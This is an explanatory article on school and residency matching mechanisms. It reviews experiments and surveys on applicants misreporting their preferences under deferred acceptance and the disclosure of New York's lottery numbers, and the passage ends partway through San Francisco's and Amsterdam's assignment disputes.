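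*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools after they had submitted their ranked lists of hospitals and before they knew the results. Of these, 17% said their list was not their true order of preference. Most of this group gave reasons such as family or location, and may have taken "preferences" to mean professional ones. Only 5% of the sample said they had ranked strategically. These students' lists matched their own forecasts of how happy they would be at each hospital less closely than honest students' lists did, which suggests that they really had misreported their preferences.

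However, people may not admit to misreporting. In the Israeli telephone survey, only 55% of respondents who had made the scholarship mistake admitted it. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this problem by having medical students rank options whose value was known. Shortly after the 2017 deadline for residency lists, 1,714 students ranked five imaginary hospitals. A place at the best paid a $50 gift card, and one at the worst paid $7.50. The instructions said that the residency match's own algorithm would decide the result and linked to the match's training materials. Each student received a random test score that affected how the hospitals ranked them, but every student had some chance at every hospital, so misreporting always lowered expected earnings.

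In this task 23% of the students misreported, mostly by putting hospitals in the wrong order and sometimes by leaving some out. The rate was 33% among those who said they had misreported in the real match, which supports using the task as a guide to real behaviour. Students were more likely to rank honestly if they had higher random scores, as in Li's experiment, or if they did better on a test of logical reasoning. Both possible reasons for weaker applicants' mistakes therefore seem to play a part.

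### Parents in the laboratory

Graduate applicants submit their own rankings, whereas parents usually do the ranking in school choice. Almost all laboratory studies of school choice have used university students. For *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester, England, and 216 students for comparison.

Parents competed in groups of 18 for 18 seats at seven schools. Each parent ranked the schools only once, under one of three mechanisms, and could earn £55 for a place at the top school or £2 for one at the bottom school. The screen showed how many people had higher priority at each school and how many others would most like to go there.

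The first was deferred acceptance. The second, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, is designed to recover the swaps that deferred acceptance rules out. It runs deferred acceptance, finds the schools that never rejected anyone, makes their places final, removes those schools and their pupils, and runs again with the rest. In the version of the earlier example where Ben and Cal each wanted the other's school, Z never rejects anyone, so Ana's place there becomes final. With Ana gone, Ben gets X and Cal gets Y. The third, the rank-minimising mechanism, does not use priorities. It counts a pupil's first choice as 1, second choice as 2 and so on, and picks the assignment with the lowest total. Under the second and third mechanisms, pupils can sometimes get a better place by misreporting their preferences.

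| Mechanism | Parents who ranked honestly | Hurt themselves by misreporting | Gained by misreporting | Average position of assigned school on true list | Pupils with justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 26% | 13% | 0% | 2.84 | 14% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | 29% | 27% | 0% | 2.74 | 29% |
| Rank-minimising | 23% | 41% | 6% | 2.35 | 51% |

The differences in parents' honesty between the strategy-proof mechanism and the manipulable ones were too small to distinguish from chance. The measure is strict, since it counts a parent who swapped the sixth and seventh schools as misreporting. Still, about 88% of parents had passed a quiz on how their mechanism worked.

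No parent gained by misreporting under deferred acceptance, as strategy-proofness guarantees. Parents could have gained under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, but none did, and more than a quarter got a worse school than they would have by reporting honestly. Freer and his co-authors argue that deferred acceptance protects families both because no false list can help them and because most false lists make no difference.

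Parents and students were about equally honest under deferred acceptance, which is reassuring for the older experiments, but they made different errors. Some participants had high enough priority at their favourite school to be certain of a place if they ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance, only one of the 24 parents in this position did not rank it first, compared with 16 of 48 students, so the parents' misreporting looks deliberate. Parents and students who did better on a reasoning test were also less honest, the reverse of what Rees-Jones and Skowronek found among medical students. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the opposite results.

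### Honest without knowing why

Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, tested whether honest ranking is a sign that people understand the mechanism. In their experiment with 209 students at Waseda University in Tokyo, some students used ordinary deferred acceptance, and others used a reversed version that starts with the school at the bottom of the list and works up. The instructions differed by only a few words. Under the reversed rule, the best strategy is to submit your true ranking upside down, whatever anyone else does.

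Under ordinary deferred acceptance, 68% of the students submitted the best list, which was their honest ranking. Under the reversed version, only 16% submitted the best list, and 31% still ranked honestly even though this was now a mistake. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that roughly half of the honest ranking in such experiments comes from people who list their true order because it is the obvious thing to do. Students who used top trading cycles and its reverse behaved similarly. Across all four mechanisms, only 14 of the 209 students both chose the best list and gave answers to three follow-up questions that were consistent with understanding the incentives.

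The reversed rule may be harder than the ordinary one, in which case the test understates how many people understand the ordinary rule. Guillen and Veszteg reply that students passed the quiz on the reversed rule about as often as the quiz on the ordinary one (71%, against 64%). But the quiz tested only whether students could follow the steps.

Honesty by default is mostly good for a school district, because a parent who simply writes down what the family wants gets the full protection of deferred acceptance. But someone who ranks honestly out of habit has no argument against a neighbour who recommends a strategic ranking instead. Guillen and Veszteg cite earlier experiments in which advice, right or wrong, easily swayed most participants.

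### Why they do it

Many applicants heard the guarantee and didn't believe it. A survey after Israel's 2014 match asked whether there was an advantage in ranking programmes where one had a better chance, and included a reminder that the organisers had made clear there was none. Even so, 18% of the 367 respondents said yes, and most of them couldn't explain why. Another 21% said no but couldn't explain their answer. Hassidim and his co-authors also quote a 2015 report on Denver and New Orleans by the Center on Reinventing Public Education, an American research group. Many parents interviewed for it could repeat the official advice to list schools in their true order, but "few parents actually trusted this message". They followed their own mistaken theories of how the match worked.

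There is much less evidence that applicants distrust the organisation running the match. Among the medical students, 97.3% trusted the matching programme to run the algorithm honestly, yet 23% misreported. Those who didn't trust it were not detectably less honest, but there were fewer than 50 of them, too few to rule out a difference. In the Israeli telephone survey, only three people attributed the scholarship mistake to misunderstanding or mistrusting the system, and respondents rated their satisfaction with the matching system at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Parents who already dislike their school district could well be different.

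Low expectations are the best-supported explanation for misreporting, because two experiments assigned people's prospects at random and found more misreporting among those with poor ones. A field experiment in Mexico City may show the same thing. Matteo Bobba and Veronica Frisancho gave pupils a mock version of the high-school admissions exam and told some of them their scores. Those who had underestimated themselves then listed a larger share of academic programmes. Bobba and Frisancho think these pupils had learned something about their own ability. Hassidim and his co-authors think it more likely that the pupils had stopped leaving out programmes they believed they couldn't get into.

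Pessimism alone doesn't explain the scholarship mistake. An applicant who thinks a scholarship is out of reach might not bother to list the funded place, but has no reason to list it below the unfunded one. That order makes sense only if the applicant thinks they could lose the place by asking for the money first. In the telephone survey, the most common reasons applicants gave for the mistake were slim chances and a wish to improve their odds of admission.

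This looks like a rule of thumb from other settings. Putting an attainable school first does help under the Boston mechanism, and a job applicant who asks for too much may lose the offer. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, surveyed 140 third-year students at one American medical school, and 63% said their perceived competitiveness would influence their residency list at least moderately. The Colchester experiment gives stronger evidence. Participants tended either to move schools they thought unattainable down the list or to move a popular school up, and each habit was about equally common under all three mechanisms. If they had been responding to the mechanism, their behavior would presumably have differed from one to another.

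*Truth-Telling and Information Design in School Choice Problems* (Sun and He, 2026) describes a more sophisticated form of the same confusion. When schools rather than applicants make the proposals in deferred acceptance, an applicant can sometimes gain by misreporting. In the paper's model, applicants who are unsure which side proposes may misreport even when applicants propose and honesty is safe. This could apply to people who have read about matching theory, but it seems unlikely to explain many of the Israeli applicants who misreported, because the organisers had told them directly that honesty was best.

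Fear of disappointment would make misreporting reasonable. *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness* (Meisner, 2021) models people who dislike rejection and enjoy getting whatever they ranked first. Such people may sensibly give up a small chance at a favourite school to be "accepted" by a safer one, so deferred acceptance isn't really strategy-proof for them. Rees-Jones and Skowronek looked for a related effect by asking a random half of the medical students where they expected to match and reminding them of their answer as they ranked, but this made no difference. A reminder is a mild intervention, so the result doesn't rule out fear of disappointment. However, fear of rejection also fits badly with parents who moved popular schools up their lists.

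### What the mistakes cost

Some economists reply that most of this misreporting is harmless. If an applicant had no chance of a scholarship, leaving it off the list changes nothing. In *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, Artemov, Che and He (2017) found that a noticeable share of applicants to Australian universities made choices that could not have been best for them, but that most of these choices had no effect on where they ended up. This is what one would expect if people misreport mainly when their chances are poor.

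The Israeli figures support the reply. In the data, 130 people made the scholarship mistake, counting repeat applicants once. Hassidim and his co-authors corrected these applicants' lists and reran the match. Three people gained a scholarship when the researchers moved each funded place to just above its unfunded version, and ten did when they moved it to the top of the list. So the mistake cost between 2% and 8% of the 130 at least $2,050 a year each.

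Misreporting did more harm in the experiments. About one in six of the Colchester parents who misreported under deferred acceptance got a worse school as a result, and the average drop for this group was more than two places. Medical students who misreported earned 21% less than those who didn't, partly because students with low random scores were more likely to misreport. The gap was widest among students with high scores, who had the most to lose.

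Counting only the people who lost out also makes the mistakes look safer than they were. The Israeli applicants who made the mistake were no less likely than others to be acceptable to departments for funding, so many of them were taking a real risk when they submitted their lists. And the count covers only the one mistake researchers could see. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, a review of the field, treats the existence of such mistakes as clearly established, but says most researchers don't yet regard them as central to their work.

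Misreporting can affect other people too. Under deferred acceptance, the lists parents submitted in the Colchester experiment left 14% of participants with justified envy, whereas honest lists would have left nobody with it. Mistakes also weaken the Boston superintendent's argument that deferred acceptance levels the playing field, because people who strategize needlessly can still lose out. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that medical students who had taken advice from the matching programme's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly. Advice from other students made no detectable difference after controlling for the other factors they measured. These are correlations, since students chose where to look for advice, but they suggest that access to good information can still affect who gets what.

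## New York's lottery numbers and the parents who decoded them

New York's Department of Education correctly told families to rank schools in their true order of preference, but for years it did not show them the lottery numbers that increasingly decided who got in. Parents obtained the numbers through records requests, worked out how to read them, and pooled their results to estimate what number each school required.

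### From tie-breaker to deciding factor

Before the 2003 redesign, a New York pupil could attend a zoned high school or apply to up to five others, and might get several offers or none. Principals could hold back seats until late in the process, and families gained an advantage at some schools by ranking them first. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC reformed high school admissions 20 years ago*, about 30,000 pupils a year got none of their choices. The redesign introduced deferred acceptance, under which every pupil submitted one ranked list and received at most one offer, and the number without a match fell to about 3,000.

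Before the pandemic, selective schools typically ranked applicants by grades, test scores and attendance, which left few ties for a lottery to break. Then the state cancelled its 2020 tests and many schools stopped giving grades, so for 2021 admissions the department moved all middle schools and some selective high schools to a lottery. It also removed some geographic priorities and set aside seats for low-income pupils at many popular schools. A year later, about 86 selective high schools sorted applicants into four groups by grades alone and used the lottery within each group. The top group contained 63% of the city's pupils. In a letter reproduced in the blog post *More on NYC school choice lotteries* (2022), Amélie Marian, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, wrote that a number meant only for breaking ties had become "the main deciding factor".

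Many families didn't know how much their chances had changed and based their lists on the old odds. In 2021, 7% of high school applicants (nearly 5,000) didn't match with any school on their lists, and in one Manhattan district 18% didn't. The department placed these pupils wherever seats remained. Some went to vocational schools for trades that didn't interest them, and some hearing pupils with no connection to the deaf community went to a school that taught in sign language.

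In *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a good lottery number helps by simulating the 2024–25 match. Among the tenth of applicants with the best numbers, 72% got their first choice and 1.5% matched with no school on their lists. Among the tenth with the worst numbers, 13% got their first choice and 44% went unmatched. The researchers had to reconstruct individual lists from published totals, and their simulation leaves about 16% of pupils unmatched on average, compared with about 4% in the city's figures for 2024. The 44% is therefore probably much too high, but this error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between lucky and unlucky applicants.

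### Reading the number

A New York lottery number is a string of 32 hexadecimal characters, such as 6ba829b3-fa99-4752-a931-2119fb0c1fea. Hexadecimal is base 16, so the digits 0 to 9 are followed by the letters a to f, which stand for 10 to 15. The department sorts the numbers by comparing their characters from left to right, as a dictionary sorts words, and lower numbers are better.

A child whose lottery number begins 4f is at about the 31st percentile. Two base-16 characters can form 256 pairs, from 00 to ff, and 79 of them (4 × 16 + 15) come before 4f. The system draws numbers evenly across the whole range, so about 79/256 of applicants, or 31%, should have a better number. The other 30 characters only separate the few hundred applicants in a year who share the same first two. The New York mother who toured 27 schools had a daughter with a much worse number. Gould reports that 86% of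 applicants were ahead of her, which corresponds to a number beginning dc or dd.

Marian explained the format to parents in 2021 and later described the campaign in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023). The department had declined to give families percentiles, saying it could not calculate a number's relative rank until it knew the full pool of applicants. Marian calls this technically correct, but her simulations show that it matters little. In 1,000 simulated lotteries with 60,000 applicants, the actual percentiles were almost identical to the theoretical ones. For a school with only 600 applicants, a number beginning 3a should be at the 23rd percentile, and it fell between the 21st and 25th in 80% of the simulations.

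The long strings also made parents suspicious. Parents on internet forums were convinced that the characters encoded information about a child's school or background, and that the department used it to favour some pupils. Some knew a group of children who all had bad numbers and took this as evidence of rigging, although such clusters often occur by chance in small groups. New York City DOE now publishes the code that generates the numbers. It calls a standard random generator and passes it no information about the child. This answers the theory about hidden information, at least for parents who can read code and believe that the department runs the code it has published.

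### What officials said and what they released

The department first told parents that the numbers were "truly random" but that it couldn't share them because families would not understand the long strings of digits and letters. It also said that a family could learn nothing about its chances from its number, since those chances depended on who else applied.

Marian's explanation showed that the first reason was weak. The second, which the department still gives, is partly right. A child may be 75th in lottery order among 100 applicants to a programme, but if 30 of those ahead get places they prefer elsewhere, the child is effectively 45th. Nobody can work this out from the lottery number alone, but a family could make a reasonable estimate if it also knew the school's cutoff in earlier years, provided that the rules and families' preferences had not changed much.

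The department would not release the cutoffs either. In September 2021 it rejected a request for them, saying that "a compilation of such data does not currently exist" and that producing one would require matching records from several computer systems. This worried Marian, because the match has to bring all the data together, and anyone checking its results for errors would produce the cutoffs in the process. If the department had no list of cutoffs, it was hard to see how its staff could advise families about their chances or how officials could judge the effects of their policy changes.

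New York State's Freedom of Information Law entitles parents to see information used to decide their child's admission. A parent group organised a campaign of individual requests, and the department agreed to email families their numbers, but only after the spring 2021 results. Many parents filed requests again the following winter. In February 2022 the department announced that every family would see its number on MySchools, the application website, according to Chalkbeat's *Parents find NYC's high school application process as confusing as ever*. The numbers appeared shortly before lists were due. Starting that autumn, middle and high school applicants could see them as soon as the application period opened.

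None of the department's early reasons for secrecy was about gaming, the usual argument for keeping a decision procedure secret, but disclosure did create an opportunity for it. In 2022 parents discovered that cancelling an application and starting again gave them a new lottery number. The department denied that this was a glitch but said it would fix it. In her letter, Marian suggested that the system had probably attached numbers to applications instead of to children. That design was reasonable while the numbers were hidden, but once families could see them, anyone with a bad number had a reason to start again.

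A similar problem led the city to reverse part of the policy in 2025. Families applying for nursery and kindergarten places now see their numbers only after the deadline. The enrolment office, quoted by Szarf (2025) in *Alert! Update in Application Process for 3-K Prek and K*, said the change was meant to stop people creating several accounts to compare numbers. This is the best reason the city has given for secrecy, but it concerns a flaw in how the system issues numbers, which the department could also fix by giving each child only one. The department still shows middle and high school applicants their numbers early.

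### Piecing together the cutoffs

Because the department would not publish cutoffs, Marian asked parents to help her estimate them. She advertised an anonymous online survey in parents' social media groups. Families entered the first two characters of their child's lottery number, the child's priority group, the school that made an offer, and any schools they had ranked above it.

Each school's cutoff lies between the worst number that won an offer and the best number that failed to win one. If the worst successful number begins with 51 and the best unsuccessful one begins with 5c, the cutoff must be between the 32nd and 36th percentiles. A child's number counts as unsuccessful only at schools the child ranked above the one that made the offer, because under deferred acceptance the child never competes for schools further down the list.

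The survey drew 136 answers from high school applicants in 2021, 107 of them with lottery numbers, then 253 in 2022 and 647 by May 2023. Between 7% and 9% of respondents were from low-income families, compared with about 72% of the city's applicants, and the answers covered only about a quarter of the high schools. An unrepresentative sample matters less for finding a cutoff than for an opinion poll, since one correctly reported offer shows that a number was good enough for that priority group. But the survey provided little information about schools that well-informed, better-off parents didn't apply to.

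The results showed that many applicants had listed schools they had almost no chance of getting into, even though lists were then limited to 12. Families with bad numbers often counted on schools that asked for essays, thinking that a strong essay could make up for them. At Beacon High School, one of the most popular, an applicant needed both a perfect score of 400 and a number in roughly the best 43%. Manhattan/Hunter Science gave 400 to everyone who submitted an essay, so the lottery decided among them, and only applicants with about the best quarter of numbers got in. Pupils with worse numbers had written essays that could not get them into these schools, and teachers at Beacon had spent time grading them.

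At a third school, NEST+m, pupils already enrolled in the lower grades had priority for places, and nearly all the remaining seats were reserved for low-income pupils. Hundreds of pupils in neither group still applied and wrote essays. The survey suggested that fewer than six of them had received an offer, and the department's data later confirmed this.

Parents also caught the department giving wrong information about waitlists. Pupils automatically join the waitlist of every school they ranked above the one that made them an offer, and the department's website said each applicant would get a new random number for each waitlist. Some families therefore used one of their 12 choices on a school that was out of reach in the main round, hoping for a better number on its waitlist. When parents compared waitlist positions, they began to suspect the old numbers were still in use. In July 2022 the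 department confirmed that it had not drawn new numbers for some schools. Children with bad numbers had stayed near the bottom of those lists, while some who already had good offers received several more.

These discoveries are the clearest benefit of disclosure. Parents could notice that a restarted application produced a new number, or that a waitlist followed the old order, only because they had numbers to compare. But they could catch some errors without them. Before the department released any numbers, parents had already found mistakes in the 2019 match by comparing results and knowing how the algorithm was supposed to work.

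By 2023 the department still didn't publish cutoffs, but it had improved some of its other information. Its count of applicants per school now left out those who had matched with a school they preferred, which gave a better idea of the real competition. It also published more about the seats and offers for each priority group, and told pupils on a waitlist how many offers the school had made from its waitlist the year before.

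### Unlimited lists and official odds

In October 2024 the city removed the 12-school limit, so high school applicants can now list as many programmes as they like. Chalkbeat's *NYC middle and high school admissions are changing* (2024) reports that about 38% of applicants had been filling all 12 places. For them, the limit had weakened the guarantee that ranking schools honestly is the best strategy. That guarantee now holds in full for the main match, so applicants lose nothing by listing a long shot or a school whose waitlist they want to join.

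Few families can research more than 700 programmes, so most still have to decide where to stop. One mother told Chalkbeat that 12 was already "more than enough" and that the change felt like more work. The department strongly recommends listing at least 12, and says that about 98% of pupils who list 12 get an offer from their list. The overall rate was already about 96% in 2024.

Requiring longer lists would also have a drawback. In the simulation by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a minimum of 15 programmes matched about 4,450 more pupils but gave 4,300 fewer a place in their top three, because pupils who had previously dropped out of the competition took seats from others. The 4,450 figure is larger than the number of pupils who actually went unmatched in 2024, so only the direction of the effect is credible.

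Along with unlimited lists, the city introduced a tool that rates an applicant's chances at most high school programmes. New York City Public Schools' guide to the tool, *Chances of an Offer*, explains that economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times with small changes to application patterns. For each combination of characteristics, including lottery number, grade group and home borough, they counted how often an applicant got an offer. Families see a rating of "high" (a chance of about 99%), "medium" (about half of applicants with this rating should get an offer) or "low" (a chance of about 1%).

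The tool provides the kind of estimate that officials had once said a lottery number couldn't support. Families no longer need to read hexadecimal or find Marian's survey. But "medium" presumably covers everything from a poor chance to a very good one, and the forecasts depend on this year's families applying much as last year's did, when the tool itself might change how they apply. It also gives no ratings for programmes that use auditions or essays, where families with bad numbers often look for a better chance. Gould describes how the girl with 86% of applicants ahead of her worked on drawings, dramatic monologues and essays to improve her chances.

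In the tool's first season, officials corrected its odds for two popular Manhattan schools, Millennium and NYC Lab, a day before the December 2024 deadline. The odds had been based on the wrong number of open seats. Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) reports that the department emailed about 1,600 families, gave those affected until January 10 to revise their lists, and gave everyone else until December 9. Debbie Kross, president of an elected parent council, thought this was fair, but a Brooklyn mother called the longer extension for some families "incredibly unfair".

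The faulty odds did not affect the match, and because families could list as many schools as they wanted, they had no good reason to reorder their choices based on the odds. The errors could still hurt a family that left out a school because it looked hopeless, or listed too few others because one looked safe. It wasn't clear how long the wrong ratings had been online.

Another complaint was that the numbers and ratings appear in October, after many families have started touring schools. Elissa Stein, an admissions consultant, told Chalkbeat that falling in love with a school and then learning it was out of reach was "an extra heartbreak that could have been prevented" (*Middle and high school admissions season is here*). Before the tool came out, she had predicted that it would be "both helpful and disheartening" (*NYC Education Department developing tool to help applicants gauge high school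 admissions*, 2024).

Parents kept making their own estimates. In 2025, Marian was still collecting results through a form called *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results* to identify cutoffs and show how selective different schools were. NYC-SIFT, an independent website, publishes its own predictions. Its developer asked the department for the previous year's applicant numbers in each grade group and learned that they would not be ready until late November, days before the December 3 deadline. The city now shows families a rating of their chances, but not the cutoffs they would need to judge whether the rating is sensible.

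### What disclosure changed

The share of applicants who matched with nothing on their lists fell after families began seeing their numbers early.

| Year of admission | When families could see their number | Unmatched, citywide | Unmatched, Marian's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | After results, on request | 7% | 22% |
| 2022 | Shortly before lists were due | 7% | 8% |
| 2023 | From the start of applications | about 5% | 1.5% |
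| 2024 | From the start of applications | about 4% | – |

The citywide figures fit the idea that disclosure helped families make more realistic lists, but they don't prove it. By 2023 families had also had two years to learn the new admission rules, and the department was publishing better information about seats.

The survey figures are harder to interpret. In 2021 parents had to file a request to get their lottery number, and those who did were often upset about their results. By 2023 anyone could take part, and most respondents had seen the earlier cutoffs. Marian says it is unclear whether these families changed their behaviour or were simply a different group. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) overstates her findings when it cites the survey as showing that cutoffs reduced the unmatched rate.

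Their own laboratory experiments are better evidence that early numbers can help when lists are short. In the simplest version, six pupils compete for three schools with two seats each. They all agree on which school is best and which is worst, and each can list only one. If nobody knows their lottery number, it makes sense to list either the best school or the middle one, depending on how much better the best one seems. Nobody lists the worst, so its two seats stay empty and at least two pupils get no place. In theory, 59% of pupils get a place on average. If they know their numbers, the first two can list the best school, the next two the middle one and the last two the worst, and everybody gets a place. In the experiments, participants who knew their numbers got significantly more places and earned more money.

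Knowing a lottery number is less useful when some pupils have priority at a school. When Huang and Zhang gave three of the six pupils priority at a neighbourhood school, the predicted match rate was 63% if pupils didn't know their own numbers and 87% if they did. It reached 100% only if pupils also knew the numbers of those with neighbourhood priority. Oddly, among pupils who knew only their own number and had no priority anywhere, one with the fourth-best number should list the worst school, while one with the fifth-best should gamble on the best.

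This argument for disclosure depends on lists being short. Under deferred acceptance with unlimited lists, all six could rank every school honestly and get the same result without knowing their numbers. In New York today, seeing a number early therefore helps mainly by saving time. Families can skip tours and essays for schools they have almost no chance of getting into, and parents can prepare a ten-year-old for likely disappointment. Nobody appears to have measured how many hours the change has saved or how many wasted applications it has prevented.

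The share of applicants getting their first choice also rose, from 48% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, according to New York City Public Schools' *2024 Admissions Cycle Data Release* (2024). This is poor evidence that families were better off, because a family that sees a bad lottery number and leaves its favourite school off the list may be recorded as getting its first choice when it got a school it liked less, just as in Boston under the old mechanism.

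A family may also keep its favourite on the list but move it below a safer school, which can only hurt. In the experiments with randomly assigned scores, people who knew they had poor prospects were more likely to misreport. That gives some reason to worry about New York, which shows every family its number and so tells the unluckiest applicants that their prospects are poor. But Marian cites a laboratory experiment by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov in which information about cutoffs made people more honest, though participants there applied to one school at a time. There seems to be no study of how seeing a lottery number affects honest ranking in New York.

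The advice families hear doesn't always separate which schools to list from how to order them. In 2022 Epicenter NYC, a local news site, asked Marian whether a family with a bad number should put big schools "up high in the list". She replied that large schools were "definitely a better bet". Parents could easily misread this, like the advice to build a "balanced" list, as a hint about the order. Szuflita (2022) was more explicit in *Everyone. Calm down about your middle school random numbers*, telling parents to rank schools in their true order of preference whether their number was good or bad. The department's guide to its tool gives the same advice.

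The effect on trust is the hardest to judge because no survey seems to have compared parents' trust before and after the numbers came out. Marian believes that secrecy was the main cause of their mistrust and that a clear explanation from the start would have prevented much of it, which is plausible given what parents were writing online. But disclosure also gave parents new reasons for suspicion, since it exposed the restarted applications and the unchanged waitlists. In June 2022, after applicants had seen their numbers, parents and pupils with no match still rallied outside the department's headquarters (News 12, *Parents, students protest school lottery system outside Department of Education building*, 2022).

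Any benefit to families was probably unequal. To use a lottery number in 2022, parents needed some confidence with hexadecimal, a link to the right online post and time to act on it. Marian expected her results to help the most privileged families most, unless the department made a serious effort to reach the others. The official tool has removed the need for arithmetic, but Chalkbeat's *How to make NYC's high school process fairer?* (2026) describes a report by advocates who found that the process still favoured families with time and money. They wanted fewer separate programmes to choose from and more counsellors to help pupils apply. City schools had one guidance counsellor for every 259 pupils.

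## San Francisco and Amsterdam, where families contested the results

San Francisco's school assignment system used random numbers only to break ties between children with equal priority, but parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly or entirely random. Parents who disliked their child's assignment tried to get it changed, whereas New York parents who were suspicious of their lottery numbers began decoding them.

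In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) examined why the system had disappointed families and the school district. They interviewed 13 parents who had applied to elementary schools, read the district's policy documents, and analysed 128 Reddit posts by 83 people with first-hand experience. They also had the lists, assignments and enrolments of 4,594 children who applied to kindergarten in 2017, which a local journalist had obtained through a records request.

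The district had introduced the system in 2011 to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved pupils in the same schools, to give families equitable access to what its schools offered, and to be transparent "at every stage of the process". Families could rank as many schools as they liked. Siblings of current pupils had priority, followed by children from the neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores.

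### An explanation nobody received

Robertson and colleagues argue that the goal of transparency rested on the unstated assumption that families would accept an assignment as fair once someone explained the algorithm's logic. For that to work, the district has to offer a clear explanation, and families have to look for it, understand it and trust it.

None of the 13 parents in San Francisco felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one said. Another had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would improve her chances at both. The second advice is wrong under any strategy-proof mechanism, and it leaves a child with no other listed option if both schools are full.

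Outsiders couldn't be sure which algorithm San Francisco's school district used. Robertson and colleagues call it a variant of top trading cycles, but a year earlier, in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) had written only that the district "appears to use" that method. Also in 2020, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues knew of no place but New Orleans that had used it. If San Francisco did use top trading cycles, the district had to give the more difficult explanation that Boston's staff had wanted to avoid. The guarantee that families can safely rank schools honestly holds for the standard version but may not hold for a variant.

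Reddit users swapped elaborate strategies, some based on extensive independent research. Robertson and colleagues also see signs of strategy in the length of families' lists. Families with neighbourhood priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, other families 11.6, and white families 16.5. This is weak evidence of strategy, because a district should want families with poor odds to submit long lists in honest order. Families with neighbourhood priority had little reason to write long lists, since 96% of their children got their first choice. One parent compared the school tours to a full-time job, and the gap may still reflect who had time to research schools.

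Parents unhappy with an assignment could enter further rounds. One told the researchers that the first result hadn't upset her much, but when the second brought no change she began to wonder whether to trust a process in which "I'm just trying to play by the rules". Reddit users recommended going to the enrolment office in person repeatedly, staying on waiting lists until ten days into the school year, or leaving the public system, all of which take time or money.

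These parents never got a good explanation, so none of this proves that one would have failed. The sample was also small. In all 12 households that gave details, at least one parent had a degree, and none of the 12 parents identified as Black. But the interviews suggest that parents would have asked for their child's chance of getting into a particular school, which was what they most wanted to know about the algorithm. New York now gives families a rough estimate of that chance.

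### Getting the first choice and still losing out

In December 2018 San Francisco's Board of Education voted to stop using the system and design a new one. The board had found widespread dissatisfaction among parents, and segregation had increased since 2011. The redesign was still under way when Robertson and colleagues published their study in 2021.

By the usual measure of success, the system did very well for the children it was meant to help. In 2017, 96% of children with neighbourhood priority got their first choice, compared with 58% of everyone else. Yet on average, children with priority enrolled in schools where 45% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57% at other children's schools. The priority did help, since the figure at their average neighbourhood school was 32%. But it couldn't help a family choose a school it had no way of reaching. When a district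 counsellor suggested a school to the mother of a child with special needs, she had to point out that it was three blocks uphill and she had no car.

An algorithm that gives families the schools they rank highly will reproduce any pattern in those rankings, and in San Francisco the rankings were already divided by race and income. Robertson and Salehi note that schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

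Parents near popular schools complained instead that living nearby did not guarantee a place, because the district had drawn some attendance areas with more children than the local school could hold. They increasingly wanted a return to neighbourhood schools, which would have suited them better than many other families. For 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants had not listed their local school at all. When the district considered giving local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods, Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, ran simulations and found that the change would make access less equitable. Policymakers rejected the idea.

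### Amsterdam's pupils who wanted to swap

In Amsterdam, families disputed the assignment rule itself. Until 2014 the city used a form of the Boston mechanism, according to lecture slides by van der Klaauw, an economist who studied the system (*Schoolkeuze*). In that year's draw, 518 children did not get a place at their chosen school and had to pick from the remaining places. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (De Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2023) later found that deferred acceptance serves Amsterdam families better on average than the old mechanism, because families had made strategic mistakes under the old one. Disadvantaged and lower-ability pupils stood to gain the most.

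Amsterdam's secondary schools, through their association OSVO, switched to deferred acceptance in 2015. A notary carried out the draw and the match on 3 June. Six days later, OSVO reported in a press statement, *matching van leerlingen groep 8 voor leerjaar 1 VO 2015/2016* (2015), that 95% of more than 7,500 pupils had a place in their top three and 99% in their top five. By then, parents were already asking why two children who each preferred the other's school could not swap places.

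Amsterdam had given every pupil a separate lottery number for each school, so two pupils could each end up at the school the other preferred. Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*. Henk has a place at school B but prefers A, and Kees has a place at A but prefers B. If they swap, both get their first choice and nobody else has to move.

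It looks like an obvious improvement until one asks how they got there. Each school has one seat, and a third pupil, Piet, also applied. Henk's true order is A, B, C, Kees's is B, A, C, and Piet's is A, C, B. The draws came out like this:

| School | Best number | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kees | Piet | Henk |
| B | Piet | Henk | Kees |
| C | Henk | Kees | Piet |

1. Henk and Piet apply to A, and Kees applies to B. A holds Piet and rejects Henk.
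2. Henk applies to B, which prefers him to Kees and rejects Kees.
3. Kees applies to A, which prefers him to Piet and rejects Piet.
4. Piet applies to C, which has an empty seat.

If Henk and Kees now swap, Henk gets the seat at A, although Piet wanted it too and had a better number there. Piet has a complaint, but not a very strong one, because he ends up at C whether they swap or not.

The stronger objection is that Piet could misstate his preferences to gain from a swap if he knew in advance that swaps were allowed. He could put B second, even though he likes it least. The first three steps run as before. Then Piet applies to B, where he has the best number, and displaces Henk, who ends up at C. Kees has a place at A, Piet's first choice, but wants B, so the two swap.

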